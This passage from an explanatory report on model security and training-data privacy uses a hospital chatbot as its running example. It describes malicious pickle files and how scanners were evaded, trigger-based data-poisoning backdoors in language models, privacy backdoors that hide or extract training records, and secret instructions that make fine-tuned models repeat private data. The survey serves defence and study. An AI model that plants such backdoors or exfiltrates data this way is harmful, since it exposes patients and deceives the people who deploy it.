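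The framework describes what each level of protection would take and leaves organisations to choose the level they need. A model's commercial value is a poor guide to how much protection the personal data in it needs. The weights file of a hospital's small chatbot may contain patients' phone numbers, even if a foreign intelligence service probably has no interest in the chatbot and a competitor could build a better one.

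Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, take a gloomier view of the field as a whole. They consulted more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and elsewhere, and conclude that the gap between AI adoption and readiness to secure it is widening. Two of the ten measures the experts rated most important would protect weights directly. One is confidential computing, which uses special hardware to shield weights and data while a program is using them. The other is a tamper-resistant hardware module for storing weights, which someone still has to design and build.

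Several of the paper's authors work for companies that could profit from its recommendations, as the paper discloses in detail. RAND had independent reviewers look for signs of bias, and the ranking also came from the experts consulted. The conflict is therefore a reason for some caution about the proposals, particularly those for more audits and testing, which one of the companies sells.

### Copying a model through its answers

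Someone without the weights can still copy much of what a model does. In distillation, a developer sends many prompts to one model, the teacher, and trains another model, the student, on the answers. The student ends up with different weights but similar behaviour. Developers often do this with their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. When an outsider does it without permission, Wang and Luan call the attack model extraction.

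Training data can pass to the student if it appears in the teacher's answers. Suppose an outsider asks the hospital's chatbot for 50,000 draft letters, and one patient's address has a one in 10,000 chance of appearing in each. The address then has a 99% chance of appearing at least once. The student may not memorise it, since it may appear only a few times in the 50,000 letters. But the outsider already has the address in the collected answers, which are easier to search than any model.

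More information can pass to the student if the teacher returns its probabilities, because the student can then learn to match the probability of every possible next word, including words the teacher did not choose. If the teacher gives "diabetes" an unusually high probability after one patient's name, the student may learn the association even if no answer mentioned it.

The hospital can measure this before offering a small distilled version of its chatbot to other clinics. It can plant canaries in the letters used to train a test version of the teacher, distil a student from it, and check whether the student gives the canaries a higher probability than similar strings that were never in the letters.

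## How can a model be attacked as software?

Extraction and membership inference attacks read from a model without changing it. An attacker can also use a model to break into the computer that runs it, because loading a model often means running code that a stranger wrote. Someone who can add to the training data can change what a model does without changing any code.

### Loading a file can run code

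Many model files use pickle, a format for saving data that is built into the programming language Python. A pickle file is a list of small instructions that Python carries out one by one to rebuild the saved data. Most of them do something harmless, such as creating a list or adding a number to it. But some data are too complicated to rebuild that way, so the format also has an instruction to look up a function by name and another to call it. A legitimate model file uses these, for example, to call the function that turns a block of bytes into a table of weights.

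However, the person who makes the file chooses the function. They could choose one that runs an operating system command, and Python would call that function while loading the file, before anyone had used the model. The documentation for Python's *pickle* therefore warns users to load only data they trust.

The danger in loading a file comes from instructions to call a function. A dangerous command stored only as text is harmless. *Malicious AI Models Undermine Software Supply-Chain Security* gives as its example of an attack a file containing the text of a command to delete everything on the computer, but loading that file would only return the text.

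Suppose an engineer at the hospital downloads a malicious model and loads it on the computer that stores the discharge letters. The model's code runs with the engineer's permissions and can copy the letters directly, even if no model has memorised them.

In *PickleBall*, Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025) cite several discoveries of malicious pickle files on Hugging Face, including some that stole credentials or gave an attacker remote control of the computer. In March 2025 they found pickle files in 44.9% of the site's repositories (project folders) with at least 1,000 downloads a month. Many of these repositories also offered the model in a safer format, so the 44.9% figure overstates the exposure. But those that offered only pickle still had more than 400 million downloads a month.

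### Scanners and restricted loaders

One defence is to scan pickle files for functions listed as dangerous. Kellas and colleagues built two malicious models that got past two leading scanners. One model used functions missing from the lists, and the other called a listed function indirectly.

A restricted loader allows only functions on a list of safe ones. PyTorch, the main library for building models, has had such a loader since 2022 and made it the default in version 2.6. This is much safer, but it also blocks some harmless models. Of 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle files, 15.4% contained a model that the loader would block. The text-analysis library flair turns the restriction off so that its own models will load, and one of those models has been downloaded over a million times. Someone with an up-to-date copy of PyTorch may therefore be unprotected without knowing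 it.

Kellas and colleagues propose generating a separate list of permitted functions for each library from that library's code. Their tool blocked all 84 malicious models in their test and loaded 79.8% of the 252 harmless ones. A determined attacker might still do damage by combining permitted functions.

### What safetensors changes

The safetensors format removes the problem by leaving out the instructions. According to PyTorch's *Safetensors* page, a file consists of a header that describes the tables of weights in JSON, a simple text format, followed by raw numbers. The loader copies the numbers into memory. The format has no way to name a function, so a file cannot make the loader call one. A 100-megabyte limit on the header also stops a malformed file from using up the computer's memory.

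Hugging Face created the safetensors format and, as it announced in *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026), has since handed it to the non-profit foundation that hosts PyTorch. The loader is a program and could have bugs. Two consultants spent a week examining its code for Trail of Bits' *EleutherAI Security Assessment* (2023). Such an audit covers the loader, but not the models that people load with it.

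Safetensors does not protect the weights from theft, since anyone who copies the file can read them. It also does not make the weights trustworthy. If someone has trained the hospital's model to recommend wrong doses, the model will recommend them whether it is loaded from a safetensors file or a pickle file. The repository may also contain other files that run code.

### Code that comes with the weights

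Weights are useless without a program that combines them with the input. Standard libraries include such programs for common designs, but the developer of a new design often has to supply the code along with the weights. Hugging Face's main library runs this code only if the user turns on a setting called `trust_remote_code`. The code then has the same access to the computer as any other program the user runs.

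*An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) found 46,097 repositories with custom code on five model-sharing sites. The study identified them by a tag or by the names of files that libraries run when loading a model. Of these repositories, 36,697 were on Hugging Face, where they made up 1.74% of all repositories. The total probably includes some projects twice, because one of the smaller sites had added a feature for copying repositories from elsewhere.

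Many repositories also contain scripts unrelated to loading the model. The researchers therefore traced which files the loading process could reach, narrowing the set from 128,487 Python files to 67,009. They ran four scanning tools on the remaining files. The table shows the results for Hugging Face.

| Tool | Repositories with a finding | Most common finding, as a share of all the tool's findings |
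|---|---|---|
| Bandit | 7.7% | A type of check that can be switched off when the program runs (78%) |
| Semgrep | 4.6% | Use of a numerical library inside PyTorch code (42%) |
| CodeQL | 5.2% | A comparison whose duration might reveal a secret (98%) |
| YARA | 7.0% | The signature of a 3D graphics file format (83%) |

Most of these findings are minor or irrelevant. Some are more serious, such as code that loads pickle files or executes text as a program, but an honest developer may have written that code for convenience. YARA, the only one of the four tools designed to recognise malware, mostly reported file formats and signs of virtual machines. The study confirmed no malicious repositories, which is mildly reassuring, although these tools can miss attacks that do not resemble earlier ones.

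The figure of 46,097 is best read as the number of places where a user has to trust a stranger's code. An attacker could publish an altered copy of a popular model, or take over a respected developer's account and add malicious code to the original. The second method is harder to guard against because users are more likely to trust a repository with a good reputation.

Siddiq and colleagues also read 612 developer discussions and found that many users thought the setting only let the library read a model's description. As of October 2025, only Hugging Face of the five sites had thorough automatic scanning, and none isolated custom code from the rest of the computer while it ran.

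### A flaw in a model server

If the program that runs a model has a flaw, an attacker may not need a malicious model. In August 2025, the security company Wiz disclosed three flaws in Triton, an Nvidia program that runs models and answers requests over a network.

Nvidia's Triton server uses a private area of memory to pass data between its parts. An oversized request could trigger an error message that included this area's name. Another feature let users register their own memory areas by name to avoid sending large inputs over the network. Triton did not check that a registered area belonged to the user, so an outsider could register the private area, read and overwrite its contents, and then take control of the server without logging in. Nvidia fixed the flaws in version 25.07.

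An intruder who controls such a server can copy the weights, read the questions staff send and alter the answers. As with PHP, the update does not undo an earlier theft.

### Training data as a kind of program

Training data, like source code, help determine what a model does, so someone can change its behavior just by editing the examples it learns from.

An attacker can poison training data by adding documents in which a certain phrase, the trigger, is always followed by a certain behaviour. Training then makes the model more likely to produce that behaviour after the trigger, as it would with any other pattern in the data. This creates a backdoor without changing any of the system's program files.

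Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models very hard to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and gave the larger models proportionally more text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. These documents began normally and turned into random tokens after a trigger.

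They wanted the models to produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise. They measured this by perplexity, which is calculated from the loss L on a text of T tokens:

perplexity = exp(L / T)

A model that considers 50 tokens equally likely at every step has a perplexity of 50. The researchers counted the attack as a success if the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output by more than 50.

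The attack failed at every model size with 100 documents but succeeded at every size with 250, raising perplexity by more than 200. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up about 420,000 of the 260 billion training tokens, or 0.00016%. An earlier study assumed that the attacker controlled 0.1% of the data, which for this model would be about 155,000 documents of the same length. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset the greater amount of clean text.

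### How far the 250-document result goes

Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour that is easy to notice and of little use to a thief. The researchers also taught a model with 6.9 billion weights to switch from English to German after a trigger. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the data. But Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviours. It adds that an attacker's main difficulty is getting any text into the training data, and that someone who can insert one web page can simply make it longer.

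A developer normally trains a model further before releasing it, which may weaken a backdoor. When Souly and colleagues trained the German-switching model on 2,000 examples of German questions with English answers, the backdoor almost disappeared. However, these examples corrected the exact behaviour the researchers had planted. A developer who does not know what an attacker planted cannot choose the corrections so well.

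Two papers disagree about how model size affects data poisoning. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) used public comments to make models favour one name over another. After the models were trained to follow instructions, the smallest kept about 40% of the effect and the largest, with 1.3 billion weights, kept less than 15%. Hu, Hu and colleagues (*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, 2026) used poisoned data to make models with up to 4 billion weights take a harmful action when a trigger appeared. This backdoor survived later training on clean data and worked more often in larger models.

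One possible explanation is that ordinary training tends to correct a general preference because the preference affects many ordinary answers, but has nothing to correct when a trigger never appears in the clean data. Hu and colleagues usually poisoned 0.1% of their data, about 240 times as many tokens as in the 250 documents, so their main results do not show that a few hundred documents are enough to create a lasting, harmful backdoor.

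The hospital should worry more about its own fine-tuning data. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on between 1,000 and 100,000 examples to switch languages after a trigger. In every case, 50 to 90 poisoned examples were enough for the attack to work more than 80% of the time. If the hospital's model behaved similarly, an attacker would need to alter fewer than 1% of its 10,000 letters, and one compromised staff account might be enough to do it. The same team made a Llama model comply with harmful requests after a trigger, so the fine-tuning results are not limited to harmless behaviour.

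### What conventional tools can check

The usual tools for checking software are still useful for models, but they mostly answer questions about files.

| Tool | What it can establish | What it cannot establish |
|---|---|---|
| Code scan | Whether a file contains known malicious patterns or risky code | Whether unfamiliar code is safe, or how the weights will respond to an input |
| Digital signature | Who signed a file, and that nobody has changed it since | Whether the model was sound when they signed it |
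| Dependency list, an inventory of a system's components | Which components and versions are in use, and so which have known flaws | Whether a component has flaws that nobody has reported |

With a dependency list, the hospital could have checked within minutes whether it was running a vulnerable version of Triton. A signature would reveal that someone had replaced the model file on its way from the developer. Neither would detect poisoned training data, because the developer would sign the resulting model without knowing about the poisoning.

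A scanner cannot search the weights for a backdoor as it searches code for a dangerous command, because the behaviour is spread over many numbers, none of which is suspicious in itself. Testing the model on normal questions does not help much either. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, poisoned and clean models scored within a point of each other on average in general ability tests, and the poisoned models almost never showed the planted behaviour without the trigger.

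A tester could try to guess the trigger, but three words from a vocabulary of 50,000 can form about 10¹⁴ different phrases. Testing them all at a thousand per second would take about 4,000 years. Guessing a similar phrase rarely helps, since Souly and colleagues' models mostly behaved normally when given one. Researchers have developed methods that try to reconstruct triggers from a model's internal values, but none can yet prove that a model has no backdoor.

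## How can tampered models steal private training data?

An attacker can tamper with a model so that training stores private data in its weights, then read the data out once the model is in use. This works even if the training computer has no network connection. Suppose the hospital fine-tunes its model on an isolated machine. Malicious code that came with the model can read all 10,000 letters but cannot send them anywhere. The hospital then moves the finished model to a server for its staff, along with any data the code has hidden in the weights.

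Models ordinarily memorise data as a side effect of training. An attacker who tampers with a model can arrange this memorisation in advance, which gives them much more control over what the model retains and how to retrieve it.

### Training code that hides data in the weights

In *Machine Learning Models that Remember Too Much* (2017), Song, Ristenpart and Shmatikov studied an attacker who writes the training program but never sees the data or watches the training. The data's owner runs the program in isolation and releases the model after checking that it is accurate on test examples. The attacker's program therefore has to store the data in the model while keeping the model accurate.

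The simplest method hides compressed training data in the last digits of a model's weights. Changing the last few digits of a weight such as 0.4173926 barely affects how well it works, so the program trains a normal model and then overwrites those digits with the data. Each weight in the study had 32 bits, and the researchers could usually overwrite about 20 of them before accuracy dropped noticeably. One text classifier had 2.6 million weights. Overwriting 22 bits in each made room for 57 million bits, enough to store 70% of its training documents in compressed form. The classifier's accuracy stayed at 80.6%, and anyone with the model file and the attacker's key could recover those documents perfectly.

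Two other methods add a term to the loss, so the data enter the weights gradually during training. One makes the weights rise and fall with the data, such as the brightness of successive pixels in a photograph. The other uses a positive weight to represent a 1 and a negative weight to represent a 0. Both store less than the first method and introduce errors.

An attacker with only black-box access can use made-up training examples instead. In one example, the model labels faces as male or female. The program adds meaningless images to the training data and labels each one "male" for a 1 or "female" for a 0, so that the labels encode a real photograph. The model memorises these labels while learning its proper task. Later the attacker generates the same images, submits them to the model and reconstructs the photograph from its answers. A photograph of 50 by 50 pixels, at four bits per pixel,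 takes 10,000 queries. With 170,000 added images, Song and colleagues recovered 17 recognisable faces, and the model's accuracy fell by half a percentage point, from 97.4%.

Data hidden in the last digits of the weights is easy to destroy, because replacing those digits with random ones does not harm the model. The methods that change the loss leave an unusual spread of weights, but the owner has to know what a normal spread looks like to notice it. The made-up examples left no visible trace in the weights, because the training was normal. Song and colleagues advise data owners to demand the training code and understand what it does.

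The experiments used small classifiers and public data, so the percentages do not apply to a modern chatbot. But a chatbot has far more weights in which to hide data. Hiding all 30 megabytes of the hospital's letters uncompressed would take one bit for every 33 weights in its model. The attacker's main difficulty would be getting the hospital to use a malicious training program, since most organisations use well-known libraries that many people inspect.

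### Weights that capture individual records

An attacker can also steal training data without changing the code. In *Privacy Backdoors*, Feng and Tramèr (2024) altered only a model's weights, and did so only once, before the victim downloaded it. The victim's ordinary training then copied private examples into the model.

A model contains many small units. Each multiplies its inputs by a set of weights, adds a constant, and passes on the result if it is positive. Otherwise, in the simplest design, it outputs zero and training leaves its weights alone. When a single example x activates a unit, one training step changes the unit's weights w and its constant b as follows:

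change in w = −η g x

change in b = −η g

Here η is the size of the training step and g measures how strongly the loss depends on the unit's output. Dividing the change in w by the change in b gives x, the training example. The attacker chose the original values of w and b, so they can calculate both changes from the finished model.

In a normal model, many examples activate the same unit, and their traces blend together in its weights. Feng and Tramèr set the weights so that very few examples would activate each of their units, and the first to do so would normally switch the unit off for the rest of training. That example then stays stored in the unit's weights through thousands of further training steps.

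They tested this on ViT, an image model, and BERT, an older language model, which they fine-tuned to sort pictures and questions into categories. From the finished weights, they reconstructed dozens of training examples across several tasks. They recovered some questions almost perfectly, including one about how to determine the date of Easter Sunday. Some units captured a blend of examples or failed to switch off.

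The tampering made the model substantially less accurate. On one set of pictures, the altered ViT was right 82.6% of the time, compared with 95.0% for an untouched version, partly because the researchers had given up some of the model's capacity for the attack. They also reported only training runs in which the model remained usable. A hospital comparing several models might well have rejected this one, though Feng and Tramèr argue that an attacker could compensate by starting with a larger model.

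An attacker generally needs a copy of the weights to read the captured examples. The researchers also recovered an image using fewer than 10,000 queries, but only from a very small model that accepted arbitrary numbers as input.

These backdoor attacks assume that the victim will fine-tune all the weights. LoRA hinders them because it freezes the original weights, and frozen weights cannot record training data. *From Efficiency to Leakage* (2026) describes a similar backdoor for organisations that train a shared model together. It works even if the victims use LoRA on most of the model, as long as they don't use it on the layer that stores the data. *MineGrad* (2026) reports recovering fine-tuning data by tampering with both the LoRA components and the original model. LoRA is therefore a better safeguard when those components come from a source the hospital trusts.

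### Why loose privacy guarantees become unsafe

In differential privacy, a number called ε limits the effect of any one record, and smaller values are stricter. An ε of 8 is a very weak limit because it still allows a model to multiply an attacker's odds that a certain record was in the training data by about 3,000.

Developers have accepted such values because ε is calculated for the worst case, in which some weight responds to one record and nothing else, and the attacker sees every training step. Real models seemed far from this case, so developers expected them to leak much less than the calculated limit.

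Feng and Tramèr showed that an attacker can create this worst case. They built a unit that responded strongly to one chosen record and to no other. If the record was in the training data, the weights attached to the unit changed in a recognisable way; otherwise, they received only the random noise that differential privacy adds. The researchers measured leakage close to the theoretical maximum just by querying the finished model. Without differential privacy, the same design can reveal with certainty whether the record was in the training data.

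This experiment used image models with some weights frozen, which made the backdoor easier to build. The mathematical guarantee held throughout, but the experiment undermines developers' assumption that real attacks would reveal less than the guarantee permits. A hospital that starts from an untrusted model should therefore choose an ε it could accept even if the attacker learned everything the guarantee permits.

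### Making membership easier to detect

Wen, Marchyok and colleagues (2024) altered model weights to improve membership inference, in a separate paper also called *Privacy Backdoors*. Their attacker needs a list of candidate records before releasing the model, but afterwards needs only black-box access to its output probabilities.

For language models, the attacker first trains the model to memorise all the candidates. When the victim fine-tunes it, training reinforces the candidates in the private dataset, while the model gradually forgets the others. The difference in loss between the two groups becomes much larger than in a normal model.

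In one test resembling the hospital's situation, the researchers made up 150 records, each linking a fictitious patient to a rare disease, for a model they fine-tuned on clinical notes. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the backdoor raised the share of members they detected from 2.4% to 93.3%. On a list of 10,000 candidates with 100 members, that would raise the number of correct flags from about two to 93, with 99 false flags in either case.

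These were small models, and in the main experiments each planted record appeared ten times, which makes detection easier. However, the backdoor did not make the fine-tuned language models noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text, so the victim would have had little reason to suspect tampering. The backdoor also exposed records that the attacker had not listed. In a test with another set of personal records, the attack detected 87% of the listed records that were in the training data and about 66% of the unlisted ones.

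LoRA reduced the 87% to 33%, and a version that also compresses the model's weights to four bits reduced it to 5%. Both made the model slightly worse at predicting text. Wen and colleagues also recommend that developers publish checksums, short codes that change if anyone alters a file. Like a digital signature, a checksum would not reveal a backdoor added by the original developer.

### Getting a chatbot to repeat its users' questions

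The developer of an open model may be able to recover the data other people used to fine-tune it, just by chatting with the fine-tuned models. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Be Careful When Fine-Tuning on Open-Source LLMs*, trained models to answer a secret instruction by repeating user questions from their training data. When someone else then fine-tuned such a model on new questions, the same instruction made it repeat questions from the new data.

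Researchers tested four Qwen and Llama models with 3 billion to 32 billion weights. They fine-tuned each on 5,000 examples from public collections, going through the data five times. In the more realistic setting, the attacker did not know how the private questions began and guessed their first words from public lists. The attacker recovered up to 76.3% of the 5,000 questions word for word.

The figure rose to 94.9% for the largest model under assumptions that favoured the attacker, who knew every first word and how many questions began with it. The attacker made 200 attempts per question, or a million in total. Even in the realistic setting, the attacker could make 2,000 attempts for each plausible first word. A hospital that limits or monitors chatbot use would have a fair chance of noticing so many attempts.

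The attacker receives many false questions along with the real ones. When the researchers supplied a correct first word, on average only about 20% to 50% of the model's output matched the beginning of a real question. Outputs that recur are more likely to be genuine, but the attacker cannot be certain about any one of them.

The attack depends on a common training setting. A fine-tuning example usually pairs a question with an answer, and several popular tools include both in the loss by default, which encourages the model to memorise the question. Leaving the question out of the loss should weaken the attack considerably. This would help the hospital less than a company with sensitive customer questions, because when a chatbot learns to draft discharge letters, the letters are the answers and stay in the loss.

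Other defences did poorly. More fine-tuning made the leak worse. Asking models in plain words for their training data exposed only some of the backdoored ones. Differential privacy nearly stopped the leak, but in a test on maths problems it reduced the model's accuracy from 14.0% to at most 4.6%.

That best result came at ε = 100, where the formal guarantee is practically meaningless. It is consistent with Feng and Tramèr's findings because the two attacks work differently. Zhang and colleagues' attack relies on the model's ordinary memorisation of whole questions, which a little noise disrupts. Feng and Tramèr's attack uses units designed to respond to a single record, which can withstand much more noise.

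### Model code that searches for secrets

Random strings such as access keys are hard to steal with altered weights alone, because the surrounding text doesn't help the model predict them. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors*, instead used the custom code that comes with some models. The attacker writes this code but has no control over the training program and no network connection. After training, the attacker can only send the model questions. By the researchers' count, nearly half of the 60 leading text-generation models on Hugging Face require users to run such code.

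Every training example passes through the model's code. A malicious version of that code searches the examples for strings formatted like keys or phone numbers and gives each one an identifier. It then trains the model to output the secret when given that identifier. Once the model is in service, the attacker enters each identifier in turn. Each answer includes a check code calculated from the secret, which lets the attacker tell real secrets from invented ones. Outsiders who extract data from a model that hasn't been tampered with often can't do this.

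The researchers planted artificial secrets in three datasets and used LoRA to fine-tune a Llama model with 3 billion weights. The secrets made up about 0.37% of the tokens, a share based on real emails.

| Task | Secrets recovered exactly | Loss in task performance |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 98.4% | 1.0% |
| Answering medical questions | 100% | 2.4% |
| Summarising emails | 99.1% | 2.9% |

An attack modelled on that of Zhang and colleagues recovered none of these secrets. When secrets made up 0.68% of the tokens, the new attack recovered only 67% of them from the same model and 85% from a model with 8 billion weights.

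Planting secrets is a reasonable way to test the attack, since the researchers had to know exactly what was in the data. They also ran the search step on real Enron emails, and it found about 99% of the sensitive strings. The least certain part of the scenario is whether a victim would choose the attacker's model.

Four code scanners raised no alerts. Google and OpenAI models reviewed the code 30 times, but they described it as unusual engineering and did not recognise the theft. Training took 13.8% longer, and the loss visible to the victim stayed close to normal. Li and colleagues acknowledge that someone who carefully traced the data through the code might discover the attack.

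A filter on the model's answers blocked 77% of the secrets at first, but only 6% after the researchers adapted the attack. Differential privacy with ε = 4 stopped the attack completely, but it also removed more than half of the improvement from fine-tuning on tasks that depend on fine-tuning. Malicious code running inside the training process could also turn off differential privacy.

The more promising defences therefore come before training. The hospital can refuse models that need custom code, and it can remove passwords and keys from its data. These are easy to find because they have recognisable formats, and the chatbot doesn't need to learn them. Diagnoses are harder to remove because the chatbot may need them to learn to write letters.

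### The lack of known cases

None of these studies reports a real attack of this kind. The researchers all attacked models they had fine-tuned themselves, mostly on public or made-up data. The lack of reported attacks is only mildly reassuring, because a victim's model would still work and the victim might never find out that it had leaked anything.

Such attacks may be rare because attackers have much simpler options when the victim's computer is online. The malicious models that researchers have found on Hugging Face stole credentials or opened a remote connection. An attacker who hides data in weights has to wait for the victim to finish training and then gain access to the trained model. That effort makes most sense against organisations that isolate their data because the data are valuable.

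### Allowing only ordinary training

Hospitals sometimes let a company train its own model on patient data and take the model away. The company then controls the training code and receives the weights, so an isolated room offers little protection. Hur, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *DLBOX*, propose a system for this situation that releases a model only if the training followed three rules:

- The program must prepare every record in the same way.
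- It must calculate the loss in the same way for every record, and derive the weight changes from that loss.
- It must update the model only by combining the changes from all the records.

The rules are based on the idea that legitimate training finds patterns across a whole dataset and does not need to single out a record. A program that copies the first 1,000 letters into the weights breaks the rules, however it encodes them.

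The system keeps the data and the company's code in separate areas of memory. The code can request approved operations on the records but cannot read the records or the results. The system logs each operation and checks the log against the rules before it hands over the model. The data sit in a part of the processor's memory that the hardware shields even from the cloud company that owns the machine. The hospital can check that the right software is running there before uploading anything.

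Hur and colleagues measured how many images someone could recover from a single trained model under increasingly strict controls. One dataset contained 15,000 chest X-rays.

| What the data's owner enforces | Best remaining attack | X-rays leaked |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Copying the images directly | 15,000 |
| The output must be a model file | Writing images into the weights | 1,853 |
| The model must also be accurate | Making it memorise images while it learns | 53 |
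| The code must not memorise images deliberately | Reconstructing images from weight changes | 1 |
| The three rules | Reconstructing images from the finished model | About 0 |

A tampered model could therefore store dozens of patients' X-rays and still pass an accuracy check. The full system made training image models 4% slower on average and 38% slower in the worst case, a very simple model. It made training language models about 2% slower on average. These tests assumed that the graphics processor, which does most of the calculation, was trustworthy.

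The researchers argue that no system can prevent leakage completely. A useful model must depend on its training data, so it must carry some information about that data, and someone who collects enough of this information may be able to reconstruct records. This informal argument is not a proof. It explains convincingly why some information must leak, but it does not show that an attacker can recover any particular patient's record.

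The rules also leave gaps. Someone who already knows part of a record can write a preparation step that treats all records alike but blanks out any that lack the known details. The model then learns from that record alone. The rules also cover how training proceeds but not its starting weights. The units that Feng and Tramèr built capture examples through ordinary training, so they could probably pass all three checks. The main tests cover five kinds of attack, but not this one.

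### Where the hospital's boundary should be

Isolated training still protects the hospital against code that would send the letters to a stranger. But the finished model needs the same access restrictions as the letters. If only staff who are allowed to read all the letters can use the chatbot, and nobody else can copy its weights, an outsider gains little from data hidden in the model.

The risk grows with each new group that gets access. If the hospital opened the chatbot to patients, an attacker could pose as a patient and enter the secret instruction. If it sent the weights to another clinic, a thief would have a second place to steal them from. Returning the model to its supplier for maintenance could be worse, because a dishonest supplier would know where to find the data.

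Testing the model for leaks before release would not rule them out. The hospital can check whether the model fills in blanked-out names and diagnoses, but letters hidden in the last digits of the weights would not affect its answers. The test could also miss a secret that the model reveals only in response to an instruction the hospital doesn't know.

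## How can leakage be reduced?

A developer can reduce leakage before training by changing the data, during training by limiting what the weights store, and after training by controlling what the model outputs. Earlier measures are generally more dependable, because nobody can extract a record that never reached the weights, even from a stolen copy of the model.

### Leaving data out

The simplest measure is to train on less data. A chatbot may be able to learn how doctors write discharge letters from 2,000 letters instead of 10,000, and the hospital can leave out letters from the psychiatric ward. This may make the model worse at handling rare cases. For example, the hospital might drop its only letter about an unusual disease, so the model can't learn from it. If Feldman is right, this will sometimes make the model less accurate.

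The hospital could instead drop the letters that a model is most likely to memorise. *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2026) tried to identify such texts in advance for three small models. Its best predictors ranked a memorised text above an unmemorised one at least 93% of the time. In two of the datasets, most memorised texts had many duplicates, so counting copies would have found a lot of them.

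A model may retain details from its input even if it never has to write them. Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, tested this on 26,306 German discharge summaries. They trained models to write the follow-up plan from the rest of the summary, so the names they tested appeared only in the input. They then gave each model the text before a name and the name's first letter, to see whether it could complete the name. Fine-tuning raised the smallest Llama model's correct answers from 25 to 91, but the number of different names it got right stayed at 15. An 8-billion-weight model gave fewer correct answers after fine-tuning. The evidence is mixed, but removing fields that the task doesn't need has very little downside for the hospital.

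### Filtering out secrets and personal details

A filter searches the training text for sensitive details and deletes or masks them. It works well on passwords and access keys with recognisable formats. Truffle Security used these formats to find many live credentials in public datasets. Li and colleagues' malicious model code relied on the same kind of search, and a defender can run one before such code does.

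Names have no fixed format, so Szep and colleagues combined pattern matching, a language model and manual checks to label them in the discharge summaries. Even a very good filter can leave names behind. Suppose it catches 99% of mentions, and one patient has twenty letters with five mentions in each. If the misses are independent, there is a 63% chance that at least one of the 100 mentions survives. In practice, a filter is likely to miss the same unusual name repeatedly, so most patients would be well protected but a few would have almost no protection. A stricter filter may delete disease names such as "Parkinson" and "Crohn" because it mistakes them for surnames.

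Removing names doesn't make a letter anonymous. In *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models*, Furukawa and Oprea (2026) point out that a date and place of birth can together identify someone. They also found that an attacker who knows a little about a person's circumstances can recover that person's details from a fine-tuned model much more successfully. If the filter misses a birth date, an attacker can still use the rest of the letter as a prompt to extract it.

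It is hard to test how well anonymisation works. According to RC Trust's *When language models remember too much*, the computer scientist Ivan Habernal explained in an October 2026 talk that a language model may identify a person in an anonymised text because it saw the original in training. The test then wrongly counts the anonymisation as a failure.

### Removing duplicates

Because models memorise repeated text more easily, developers usually delete extra copies before training. *Merlin* cites an earlier study in which removing exact repeats reduced word-for-word memorisation about tenfold.

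Many deduplication tools delete only passages that share at least 50 consecutive tokens, so they miss copies with small changes. In *Mosaic Memory*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) put ten copies of made-up 100-token passages into a model's fine-tuning data and measured how well a membership test could detect them. The AUC was 0.90 for exact copies and 0.59 for a single copy. When they replaced four tokens in each copy, the AUC was still 0.87, and four evenly spaced replacements were enough to get the copies past a 50-token filter. In the Pile, a widely used public training dataset, almost 30% of duplicated passages also had a near-copy with no more than four changed tokens.

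Szep and colleagues question whether repetition matters so much for personal details. In their discharge summaries, the number of times a name appeared explained less than 24% of the variation in how often the model produced it. But names also differ in other ways, such as how easy they are to guess. Noor and colleagues avoided this problem by planting the same 50 addresses and phone numbers at every level of repetition. Gemma-2-2B reproduced none of them after one copy, 36% after five and 90% after ten. This is good evidence that repetition itself causes much of the leakage, although other details may leak after a single appearance.

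Standard deduplication would do little to protect a patient with twenty different letters, because the letters share a name and an address but few long passages. The hospital could instead keep only one or two letters per patient. *Randomized Masked Finetuning* (2025) describes a version of this for emails, which removes records containing repeated addresses. The paper proposes random masking to reduce repetition without shrinking the dataset.

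### Changing how the model trains

Even without duplicates, a model memorises some texts sooner than others. *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* (2025) therefore proposes monitoring the model during training and showing it a text less often once further repetition starts to harm its performance on new text.

Another approach changes the training loss. Szep and colleagues alternated ordinary training with steps that discouraged the model from predicting the names in its data. The two goals conflicted. The model still did its task well, but it retained more personal details than it did with the other defences they tried.

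A developer can also limit how much each training example changes the model. The gradient of an example is the list of weight changes that would lower the loss on it fastest, and these changes may be large for an unusual letter. Gradient clipping scales down any gradient that exceeds a fixed length. Noor and colleagues found that this delays leakage in some models without preventing it. For details that appeared ten times in the data, clipping reduced the share that LLaMA-3.2-1B reproduced from 64% to almost none. At 50 copies, the model reproduced all of them despite clipping. Gemma-3-1B leaked more with clipping at 50 copies, 83% compared with 62% without it.

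### Differential privacy

Differential privacy combines clipping with random noise, and in return gives a guarantee that also covers attacks nobody has invented yet. Let M be a training procedure. It involves chance, so the same data can produce different models. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one unit, such as one letter. As Wang, Bu and Zhang (2026), in *Towards Hyperparameter Transfer for Differentially Private Optimization*, set out the standard definition, M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

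Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

With ε = 2, the factor e^ε is about 7.4. Let S be all the models that complete "Mrs Novak was treated for" with the right illness. If training without her letter produces such a model 1% of the time, training with it can do so at most 7.4% of the time, plus δ. The protection is much stronger for a random access key. If a model trained without the key had a one in 10²⁰ chance of producing it, multiplying that chance by 7.4 would make no practical difference.

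The δ term allows for rare failures and has to be tiny. A procedure that published one of the hospital's 10,000 letters at random would satisfy the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/10,000.

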